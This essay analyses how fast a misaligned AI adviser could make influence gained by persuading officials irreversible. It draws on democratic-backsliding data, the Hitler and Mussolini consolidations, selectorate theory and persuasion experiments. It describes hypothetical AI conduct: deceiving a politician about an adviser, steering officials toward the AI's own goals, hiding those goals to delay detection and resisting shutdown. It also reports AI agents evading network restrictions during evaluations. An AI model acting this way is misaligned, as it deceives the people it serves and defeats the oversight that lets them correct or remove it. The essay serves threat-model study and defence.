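# How fast a misaligned AI could make power won by persuasion irreversible

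## What it means for power won by persuasion to become irreversible

An AI system could come to control a country's decisions without force or hacking if the people who make those decisions followed its advice. Suppose that most of a government's ministers, many of its legislators and its senior generals rely on the same AI adviser. It writes their briefings, sorts their mail and answers their questions at any hour. Its advice is usually better than their staff's, but its goals differ from theirs. Over two years it persuades them to build more data centers, loosen the rules on AI and move skeptical colleagues into other jobs, with a good argument for each step. Nobody has broken a law. The officials could still stop taking the advice, and voters could still replace the officials. Later, neither may be possible, so whether anyone can undo the AI's influence depends on how long these options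 last.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's generative AI on the Pentagon's network. Citing his announcement, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that tells a busy politician a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. Over the next month, the chief of staff remarks on the adviser's absences, a think tank publishes a critical report and angry constituents write in. All of this traces back in some way to the same AI, but the politician has no more reason to doubt this claim than the AI's many other surprising claims that turned out to be true. Even assuming the worst about the AI's motives and the lack of precautions, the essay claims only that such a system could convince most people of something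 mildly outlandish, not that it could convince them of anything at all.

The AI also would not have to win over everybody. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that in a strongly hierarchical government, it is enough to influence the leaders, who influence the people under them.

### The coalition and its members

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines the term slightly more narrowly, as a system that acts autonomously toward a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. The broader definition also covers an AI adviser whose goals differ from its users' but only occasionally conflict with them. Power won by persuasion is control over decisions that such a system gains by convincing people, without force or hacking.

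An AI-backed coalition consists of the officials and other people whose actions together serve the AI's aims, whether or not they know it. A minister who knows that his AI adviser has an agenda, and finds the arrangement useful, is a knowing member. A legislator who votes for a data-center bill because the briefing was convincing is an unknowing one. Human conspiracies have had unknowing members too. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario about a company head who seizes power with the help of AI, mentions dictators who exploited human "pawns" with little knowledge of the overall plan. With an AI at the center, every human member could conceivably be unknowing. That would make the coalition fragile in one way, because learning the truth and believing it would be enough to make members leave. A knowing member already knows the truth and would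 need some other reason to leave.

Consolidation means removing the ways others could take power from those who hold it. Leaders consolidate when they fill the courts with allies, postpone an election or replace officers who might refuse an order, and human leaders have mostly needed years to do this. AI adds another way to consolidate power. The research organization Forethought warns in *AI-enabled coups* that strikes and civil disobedience could lose their force after a coup if AI systems did the strikers' work, and that the new rulers could replace even their loyal supporters with AI.

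Reversal is the undoing of all this: someone removes the coalition from power, or removes the AI's influence over decisions, or does both.

### Why persuasion-won power can be undone at first

The AI in the opening case holds no office. Its advice takes effect only when a minister signs an order and civil servants, police officers and soldiers carry it out. All of them have to keep cooperating, and people can change their minds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that institutions stay in line with human interests partly because they cannot run without human participation. As AI takes over the work, institutions depend less on people, who could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible. On this account, no AI has to scheme for this to happen, because companies and states already have incentives to hand the work over.

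While the dependence lasts, people can reverse the power in three main ways. Voters can replace the leaders in an election, which the law requires by a set date. Courts, legislatures and regulators can overrule a decision, remove an official or order an agency to stop using the system. Members of the coalition, or the people who carry out its orders, can defect, meaning they stop cooperating.

All three routes depend on people whom the AI may also be advising. This suggests that power won by persuasion could become permanent in two ways. The coalition may stop needing anyone's cooperation because machines now do the work of clerks and soldiers, or it may still need cooperation that nobody ever withdraws. Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the politics of AI development, distinguishes two similar outcomes. He puts a "hard" point of no return at the moment when AI systems can prevent people from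 turning them off, and a "soft" one at the moment when people no longer want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military or people's own relationships. He thinks the soft one is about as difficult to recover from and will probably come first.

A reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today cannot mark a point of no return. Alfour replied that he meant a situation in which hardly any independent will to govern is left. The objection still partly applies to the soft version, because an outside observer cannot tell whether convinced people will stay convinced for six months or sixty years, and so cannot confidently say that opinion will never turn. The hard version is easier to recognize, but by then little can be done about it.

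### Kokotajlo's point of no return

The idea that the decisive date might pass unnoticed predates current AI systems. In October 2020, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that people who plan around AI risk should focus on the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much. He wrote that this day could come years before the visible takeover that planners were watching for instead, with AIs in firm political control, giving orders and monopolizing violence.

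Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a laboratory still has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to release their own. In the second, weaker AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is not yet very capable except at persuading people, and the ideological factions with the most money and data have used it so effectively that public debate no longer works. Governments and AI projects cannot take the risk seriously because they are always distracted. The persuaders in this example are human factions pursuing human causes, not an AI with goals of its own, so the danger differs from that of a misaligned adviser. But the example shows how persuasion alone could rule out a remedy while every office and institution stayed formally in place.

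In the comments, a critic objected that there is no such day, because a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. The critic gave the example of a one-kilogram ball dropped from rest, which gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can hold 19.6 units will stop it during the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong will stop it during the first four. The question of when it became too late to catch the ball therefore has no definite answer unless we say which net. Influence over the future is also far messier than a falling ball, so the critic expected it to be lost through a long series of events, none of which marks the end.

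Kokotajlo accepted most of this. His post had already acknowledged that control might be lost over several years, and that the loss might have begun. He added that he had always meant the term relative to a particular group and its current influence. Later work has also moved toward treating loss of control as a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats partial loss as common in any complex system, and as recoverable where other systems can absorb the failure and rebuild.

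The objection is right, but we can still define a reversal window if we specify the routes by which the power could be reversed. Here there are three: elections; formal checks by courts, legislatures and regulators; and defection. The window runs from the time when the coalition gains decisive influence to the point of no return, after which no available route has more than a small chance, such as 5%, of removing the coalition or the AI's influence. The threshold is above zero because chances rarely fall to exactly zero.

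The choice of level matters more when the chance of removing the coalition falls slowly. In an invented case, that chance starts at 80% and halves every year, reaching 5% after four years and 1% after a little over six. Someone who sets the level at 5% and someone who sets it at 1% would then disagree by more than two years about when it became too late. If the chance halves every month instead, they disagree by about ten weeks, which hardly matters to anyone waiting for an election. A country can also delay the point of no return against the same AI by strengthening its checks beforehand.

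### Detection plus response

A route that exists on paper is no help if it takes too long. For any check, the condition is:

*time to detection + response time < time to the point of no return*

Time to detection and time to the point of no return both start on the day the coalition gains decisive influence. Response time starts when people notice the problem and ends when the check takes effect. If people notice after 8 months and an election needs another 14 to change the government, the check takes effect after 22 months. That is soon enough if the point of no return comes at 30 months, but not if it comes at 18.

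*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of control over AI. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". A warning or an audit after that point does not count as control.

They also recount an incident that shows how slow detection can be. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Detection should therefore count as complete only when people who could start a response understand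 what is happening, which may be well after the first odd sign.

That lag of about two months arose inside a technology company, over behavior that left traces on a network, and persuasion leaves less evidence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that an AI's consolidation of power might go unnoticed because it looks natural and even beneficial to the people watching. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as open-source intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety about how outsiders might detect a loss of control. One of their two threat models is close to the opening case. In it, an institution legitimately deploys an AI agent, which then goes beyond what anyone asked of it. Its operators review its work less and less critically, and gradually hand over authority that they never meant to give. Detecting this requires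 monitoring the operators as well as the AI. The public traces include procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which Bollinger and colleagues rate as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value as evidence. If a government buys more AI every year, for example, that could mean that its AI adviser controls its decisions, or only that officials find the product useful.

The three quantities in the condition also depend on one another. A misaligned AI can delay detection by concealing its aims, and a coalition can delay the response by postponing an election or withholding funds from a court. A public challenge may also prompt the coalition to consolidate faster and so reach the point of no return sooner. Times measured in calm conditions, such as the usual length of a court case, are therefore probably too optimistic. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success either,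 since a court can rule in time and still be ignored.

### Removing the leaders and removing the AI

A country can remove its human leaders without removing the AI's influence, or the reverse. Suppose voters throw out every minister in the opening case. The new ministers inherit an adviser that knows every file and has a record of being right, and the civil service depends on it. If they keep it, the AI has lost some members of its coalition but can recruit their successors. Suppose instead that a court orders the government to switch the adviser off, but only after the leaders have packed the other courts and postponed the next election. Shutting down the AI then leaves the country with an ordinary human autocracy.

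Opponents may not know which of these reversals they need. AI Futures Project observes that a company head who seizes power with a loyal AI looks basically identical from the outside to an AI that exploits the company head and later turns on him. Opponents who mistake the first case for the second might try to shut down the AI when the problem is the company head. Those who make the opposite mistake might replace the leaders but would leave the AI in place.

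Constitutions provide for the removal of leaders, often on set dates. Removing an AI's influence has no set date, and would take more than switching the AI off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that control can become difficult even while shutdown remains possible, because once AI has spread through institutions, an effective intervention may need coordinated action, independent alternatives and a clear idea of which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. Statutes, contracts and appointments based on the AI's past recommendations would remain in place. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts people becoming unable to decide collectively to shut their AI systems off as a loss of control in itself.

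So each reversal has its own response time and its own point of no return, and a full recovery has to meet the condition for both. The order probably matters too. If the leaders are removed first, the AI can keep advising the agencies that manage the handover. If the AI is removed first, the leaders lose the adviser that was coordinating them, and the unknowing members of the coalition may have little reason to keep working together.

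## How long human leaders have taken to consolidate power

Human leaders who try to make their power permanent usually need years, and some lose it after a decade of trying. The largest body of evidence on this comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores the democratic institutions of almost every country each year. Its data show how long the means of removing a leader tend to last when ordinary politicians and generals try to eliminate them, but not how fast an AI-backed coalition would move.

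### How V-Dem dates a decline

V-Dem's researchers use the term autocratization for a substantial and lasting decline in a country's democratic institutions. They detect it with a method that Maerz, Edgell and colleagues introduced in *Episodes of regime transformation*. The method uses the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. An episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts only if the losses add up to at least 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, regains 0.10 over five years, or barely moves for five years in a row.

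Some countries recover from democratic decline. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) searched for episodes of decline followed within five years by an episode of improvement, a pattern V-Dem now calls a U-turn. They admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but most countries hold at least one election in that time. They link decline to recovery mainly by timing, since they cannot show in every case that resistance to the decline produced the recovery.

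V-Dem's method can date the start of a decline only in hindsight, once small losses have added up. Cambodia, for example, joined the list of declining countries only with the data for 2025, although its decline began around 2015. So when V-Dem reports that a country stopped its decline four years after it started, people there may have spent much of that time unsure that anything unusual was happening.

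The five-year limit also leaves out late recoveries. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and ended in 1983, but this does not count as a U-turn because six years separated the end of the decline from the start of the recovery. Like most measures of democracy, the scores also rely at least partly on subjective judgments (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*), so a difference of a year between two countries probably means little.

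### Recovery usually comes early

Democracies have broken down much more often than they have been lost permanently. V-Dem counts 99 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 64 of them since 1994. In about 80%, democracy broke down and the country became an autocracy. Yet 46% ended in a U-turn after the breakdown, and in a further nine cases (11%) the country stopped the decline before democracy broke down.

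Countries that recovered halted their democratic decline about four years after it started, on average, and reversed it by about six, or roughly one electoral cycle. V-Dem found no democracy that had broken down and regained its former level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia, and it considers reversal close to impossible after a decade.

The averages of four and six cover only countries that recovered. They leave out countries that were still declining in year four and never came back, so they don't measure the reversal rate, which is the chance per year that a coalition still in power is removed. The cases are also very different from one another. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) object that V-Dem's turnarounds group together the liberation of the Netherlands after the Second World War, a military coup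 in Argentina and an overreaching government in South Korea. Only the last looks much like power won by persuasion.

The ten-year finding has weakened too. Chile returned to democracy in 1990, about 17 years after the 1973 coup, and the five-year limit tends to exclude such slow recoveries from the count. Bolivia, where Evo Morales governed from 2006 to 2019, now looks like a real exception. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the countries that restored democracy after a breakdown, and an opposition candidate won the presidency there in 2025. Hungary's election of April 2026 also challenges the rule. Quick recoveries seem to become rare at roughly ten years, which is a weaker claim than that ten years is a point of no return.

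According to the 2026 report, 44 countries were autocratizing at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 had been democracies when the decline began, and democracy had already broken down in 15 of them (54%). That share is below the historical 80%, but these declines are still under way, and eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years.

Elected leaders have consolidated power at very different speeds. Nord and colleagues compare them on a broad index of democracy that includes courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The United States lost about 0.22 on this index between 2023 and 2025, most of it in 2025. A decline of that size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about ten under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger drop in a single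 year, five of them in military coups and the sixth when Tunisia's president seized extra powers.

A falling score does not by itself show that a leader has consolidated power, though, because a leader can weaken a legislature quickly and still face voters on the usual date. V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when they take place, so the American figures for 2025 still use the rating of the 2024 elections, which the report describes as free and fair.

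### Recoveries that did not last

Bianchi and colleagues think V-Dem's account is too hopeful. They checked whether countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back held their regained level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, about 82% of these U-turns passed this test. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have passed, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. By the researchers' count, nearly 90% of the recoveries since 1994 did not last.

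Five of the 21 recoveries since 1994 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Leaving these out gives 14 failures in 16, or 88%, so the headline figure holds up. I am more concerned about how strict the test is. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, which is half the drop V-Dem requires to count a decline as autocratization, so some of the failures may be fairly small declines.

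Bianchi and colleagues' explanations matter more here than the exact percentage. One is that the old leaders leave people and laws behind. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but judges it had placed on the Constitutional Tribunal blocked the new government's attempts to depoliticize the media, and a president allied with the party used his veto. In Sri Lanka, Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency in 2015 after ten years. His successor promised to limit the office's powers, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many of the institutions that needed reform. In 2018 the successor tried to install Rajapaksa as prime minister, and in 2019 Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency.

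The winners may also like the powers they inherit. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom an earlier government had jailed on false treason charges, won the 2021 election promising democratic government. After some early reforms, his government began to obstruct opposition parties and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law. V-Dem's 2026 report again classes Zambia as an autocracy, though a borderline one.

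An election victory is therefore a poor endpoint for measuring how long consolidation takes. Ministers who replaced an AI-backed coalition would have the same reasons as Hichilema to keep whatever made governing easier, including the AI adviser. But the same instability also makes it harder for anyone to hold power permanently. The Rajapaksas returned to power in 2019, and mass protests drove them out again in 2022.

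### Germany and Italy

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on January 30, 1933, and Benito Mussolini became prime minister of Italy at the end of October 1922. Both took office legally, at the head of coalition cabinets in which their own parties held a minority of the posts. The table lists the step that closed each route or check, and how long after the leader took office it happened.

| Route or check | Germany | Italy |
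|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Enabling Act, March 1933 (2 months) | Law making Mussolini answerable only to the king, December 1925 (38 months) |
| Elections | Ban on all other parties, July 1933 (5½ months) | Dissolution of the opposition parties, November 1926 (4 years) |
| Independent courts | People's Court for treason cases, April 1934 (15 months) | Special Tribunal for political crimes, November 1926 (4 years) |
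| Head of state | President's death and the merger of his office with Hitler's, August 1934 (18 months) | Still open in 1943 |
| Army | Soldiers' oath to Hitler in person, August 1934 (18 months) | Still loyal to the king in 1943 |

Persuasion helped Hitler into office, but only a few people had to be convinced. His party never won a majority in a free election. Its best result was 37% in July 1932, and its share fell to 33% in November. Then the former chancellor Franz von Papen and others around President Paul von Hindenburg convinced the president that conservative ministers could keep Hitler in check. Hindenburg could still dismiss Hitler as chancellor at any time, and he was commander-in-chief of the army.

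After that, the Nazis consolidated power largely through violence and emergency law. On February 27, 1933, arson destroyed the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 44% in the election of March 5 and needed their nationalist partners for a majority. The Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution, required a two-thirds vote. The Reichstag passed it by 444 to 94 while the Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding and stormtroopers filled the building. Only the Social Democrats voted no. The Catholic Centre Party voted yes after Hitler promised to respect the churches and the powers of the president.

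The remaining checks on Hitler were President Paul von Hindenburg and the army. The generals saw the SA, the Nazi stormtroopers, as a rival because its leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted his men to become the core of a new army. On June 30, 1934, Hitler's forces began killing Röhm and dozens of others, including General Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor. The army command accepted the killings, even Schleicher's. When Hindenburg died on August 2, a law the cabinet had approved the day before gave his powers to Hitler, and soldiers immediately swore an oath to Hitler. Eighteen months after he became chancellor, nobody in Germany had the legal authority to dismiss him.

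Mussolini was slower, partly because he needed other parties' votes for longer. The Fascists held 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. When their squads marched on Rome, the prime minister asked for martial law. The army could probably have dispersed the marchers, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign the order and appointed Mussolini prime minister. Liberal and Catholic deputies then helped him win a vote of confidence by 306 to 116, many of them believing that being in office would moderate him. In November 1923, parliament passed a law that gave two-thirds of the seats to the list with the most votes, as long as it won at least a quarter of the total. The Fascist list won about 65% of the vote the following April, after a violent campaign.

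In June 1924, Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced the violence in the election, and Mussolini nearly lost power. Most opposition deputies walked out of the Chamber and waited for the king to dismiss him, which seemed possible for about six months. The king did nothing, and on January 3, 1925, Mussolini told the Chamber that he took responsibility for everything that had happened. Over the next two years, new laws closed off parliament, the parties and the courts as ways to challenge him.

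The king kept the right to dismiss Mussolini and used it on July 25, 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily and Mussolini's own Grand Council had voted against him. This way of removing him had survived almost 17 years of full dictatorship, although it took a losing war for anyone to use it. Whether Italy passed its point of no return in 1926 depends on how likely such a dismissal looked then. I doubt many Italians would have put the chance at even 5%.

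In both Germany and Italy, persuasion worked best on a few people who held formal powers and chose not to use them. Hindenburg, Victor Emmanuel and the leaders of the moderate parties could each have stopped the consolidation of power at little legal risk. Most of them seem to have thought they could still do so later.

Germany and Italy are famous because the attempts there succeeded, so estimates based on famous cases will make the human pace too fast and the failure rate too low. The Kapp Putsch of 1920, in which right-wing troops seized Berlin, collapsed within a week in the face of a general strike. Hitler's attempt in Munich in 1923 lasted less than a day, and South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and failed. V-Dem's data have a milder form of the same bias. They omit would-be autocrats whom opponents stopped before the index had fallen by 0.10, so the 80% breakdown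 figure overstates how often such attempts succeed.

Counting from the day a leader takes office, as the 18-month figure does, also leaves out the years he spent gaining followers. Hitler had led the Nazi Party since 1921, and by January 1933 the SA had around 400,000 men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000.

### The order in which dictators gather power

Even after a dictator has closed the legal routes to removing him, his own allies can still do it by a coup. The political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can credibly threaten a coup, from established ones, who have become so powerful that the threat is no longer credible. Becoming established is dangerous because allies who suspect that the leader is gathering power at their expense have a reason to remove him while they still can. The leader therefore has a reason to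 move in small steps.

In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced eight signs of personal control for 466 dictators between 1950 and 2010. The signs include promoting loyal officers, creating a paramilitary force and turning the ruling party's executive committee into a rubber stamp.

Most dictators start with appointments. On the civilian side, 166 began by making government posts depend on personal loyalty, 83% of them in their first year. On the military side, 139 began by promoting loyal officers, 84% of them in their first year. Control over who sits on the party's executive committee seems to take longer. The 13 leaders who began there took 5.4 years on average, or a little over three if we exclude one who took 31. Nearly half of the 13 did it in their first year.

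Dictators often purge the officer corps, jailing or killing officers without a fair trial, only after several years in power. Only seven made a purge alone their first military move, and they lasted 3.7 years on average, compared with 8.8 for all dictators. Another 43 began by purging officers and promoting loyalists at the same time. But 29 made purges their second military move, about six years after the first, and they stayed in power for 16 years on average. Purges may be safer once loyal officers are in place to carry them out, but these figures cannot prove it, because only dictators who had already survived for years could purge late.

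On average, personal control grows quickly in the first years and levels off only after about 20 years. These timelines start later than V-Dem's because the leader already heads a dictatorship. The data are also yearly, so a leader who installs his loyalists in two weeks looks the same as one who takes eleven months. That difference could matter a great deal for a fast-moving AI.

### What sets the human pace

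Some of the delay comes from building a force. Mussolini turned his squads into a state militia within three months of taking office, but the squads already existed. A leader who starts with nothing has to recruit, arm and pay people without alarming the army he already depends on. Hitler's force, by contrast, was so large that the generals wanted it cut down before they would commit to him.

Leaders spend more of the time waiting. Judges and other officials often have fixed terms, and a leader who follows the rules has to wait for seats to come free. Bianchi and colleagues cite Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, whose sixteen judges serve twelve-year terms, as a model of protection. If the terms ended at even intervals, a government that could choose every new judge would still need almost seven years to fill nine of the seats. Leaders can shorten the wait by breaking the rules, as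 Law and Justice did in Poland when it refused to recognize judges appointed by the previous government. This is faster, but everyone can see what is happening. Hitler was lucky with the last vacancy he needed, the presidency. Hindenburg died at 86, and a healthier president might have remained an obstacle for years.

A leader also needs people to fill the vacant posts. They must be loyal, and at least some must be competent, but the leader can't observe loyalty directly. One shortcut may be to recruit from a familiar institution. During the presidency of Jair Bolsonaro, a former army officer, the number of military personnel in senior government roles in Brazil rose by 438. Most leaders learn who is reliable by watching people over months or years, and they still make mistakes, as Hitler did with Röhm, one of his oldest allies.

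Bargaining also takes time, because each general, party leader and regional boss wants something different, and promises made to one may offend another. Hitler had to reassure the Centre Party about the churches and the army about the SA, and he could not reassure the army without turning on his own followers. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite earlier research by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who argue that a dictator facing a divided elite can deal with each member separately, play them off against one another, and so concede less for their support. A leader may therefore prefer separate talks even though they take longer.

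All of this takes the leader's own attention, which is limited. I know of no dataset that measures this limit, but it is hard to see how a leader could avoid it. He can hold only so many conversations in a day and remember only so many grievances, and if he delegates the work, his deputies gain contacts and loyalties of their own. By the late 1920s Mussolini formally headed more than half a dozen ministries at once, but in practice his undersecretaries ran most of them.

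## Persuading many officials at the same time

Mussolini left his ministries to undersecretaries because he could not be in half a dozen offices at once. An AI adviser does not have this limit, because copies of one model can hold hundreds of separate conversations at the same time. How much time this saves depends on how many people the AI has to persuade and whether they listen.

### How many people a coalition needs

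Political scientists use selectorate theory to count the people a leader depends on. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules set the size of the winning coalition. Where two parties compete for a parliament in districts of equal size, a prime minister can stay in power with the support of just over half the voters in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters. In an autocracy, the support of a small group of generals or party officials may be enough.

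Between elections, an AI-backed coalition can be much smaller than a democratic leader's winning coalition, because the AI needs officials' decisions rather than an office of its own. Passing a contested law in the United States usually takes 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president, or 279 people if everyone votes. Where party leaders control how their members vote, the cabinet may be enough. The coalition therefore probably needs between about twenty and a few hundred people.

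Human leaders find even a group of this size expensive to hold together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, who can either buy a public good worth $20 to everybody or split the money among her supporters. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, which they prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they would rather have the public good. Advice doesn't have to shrink in this way as the coalition grows, because an AI can brief the hundredth official as well as the first with little extra computation.

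A human challenger also has trouble making believable promises. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, point out that people who help a rival into power risk losing their places afterwards to others he likes or trusts more, so deserting the current leader is a gamble. An official can follow an AI's advice without deserting anyone, and he keeps his job and his party.

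A human organizer has to recruit people one at a time mainly because the plot must stay secret. Leaders look for signs of disloyalty and purge suspects before they can act, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think that many contemplated coups, perhaps most, never happen. The organizer has to sound out each person in private and judge the reaction before approaching the next. Addressing everyone at once would be faster, but a single listener loyal to the leader could ruin the plot.

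### AI against expert human persuaders

The best evidence on how AI compares with skilled human persuaders comes from text conversations with members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

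The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI models also outperformed 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. Of the participants who started out against the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

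Most of the lead seems to come from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI models produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still won by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

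The likely reason is that the unrestricted AI made more factual claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation compared with about 12 for the slowed one. Across both humans and AI, groups that made more claims changed more minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect, because slowing the AI also made participants enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood.

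A minister who insists on two-sentence answers might therefore remove most of the AI's lead. But the AI would still argue about as well as a champion debater, and it could do so in 200 offices at once, while no human organizer can hire 200 champion debaters. The researchers measured these effects right after a conversation, and most of the change had faded when they contacted participants again five to ten months later.

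### From opinions to actions

An AI that has changed a minister's mind still needs the minister to sign something. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps with 14,779 UK adults. AI models talked to participants about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, and the researchers recorded who then signed with their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

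But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link. The ranking of the strategies is stronger evidence, because packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points.

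Opinions shifted mostly among participants who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. An AI that wants a majority for a law might therefore do better to find legislators who already lean towards supporting it and get them to act in the same week than to try to persuade opponents. Human party whips do this too, but they have less time to find out what each legislator thinks.

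It is unclear how far results on petitions apply to government officials. Officials sign documents as a routine part of their work, so they may go from agreeing to acting more readily than survey participants do. But a minister can lose her job over an order, a risk that people signing a petition about child poverty don't face.

### Officials already ask AI for advice

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a research and advisory firm. In the survey, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and now level with the shares for experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. The most common uses were background research on policy (42%) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40%).

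The survey combines politicians and their staff, so it doesn't show how many legislators use AI themselves. That may matter less than it seems, because a legislator who never uses a chatbot still reads memos that her staff wrote with one. Public employees in general use AI less. Smart Cities Dive cites a Gallup finding that 21% used it daily or several times a week at the end of 2025, about double the share in 2023.

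Chat records show more clearly what officials want from chatbots. *GovChat*, a study based on public records requests, collected 3,216 conversations from 15 US state and local jurisdictions. About 20% concerned policy analysis and 16% contracting. In some conversations, officials left value judgments to the chatbot. The chatbots got 19% of their legal citations wrong. Journalists obtained thousands of pages of similar records in Washington state. According to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025), city officials had asked for speeches, policy documents, talking points and replies to constituents.

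AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, describes in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* how Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, uses chatbots. He told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He gives it loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the result, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry answered that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

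These records show that officials already ask chatbots questions, so a misaligned AI adviser would not first have to persuade them to consult it. AlgorithmWatch does not claim that politicians have let chatbots make their decisions, and nothing in the records points to an AI with aims of its own.

### One model in many offices

Officials usually guard against a bad adviser by asking someone else, which works only if the other person's opinion is independent. Suppose a minister asks three advisers about a proposal, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in 0.8% of cases. If all three repeat the same model's answer, they will be wrong together in 20% of cases, and the minister won't be able to tell the difference from their agreement alone.

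AlgorithmWatch warns of this kind of false consensus, in which officials prompt chatbots in similar ways and get similar answers. The problem can grow as a paper moves up through a ministry, because each level may assume that the level below weighed the alternatives. Copies of a misaligned model could produce this consensus without coordinating, because they have the same training and would tend to favor the same proposals.

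Officials who use different models may still get similar advice. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, and found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot, but different companies' models had evidently learned similar answers.

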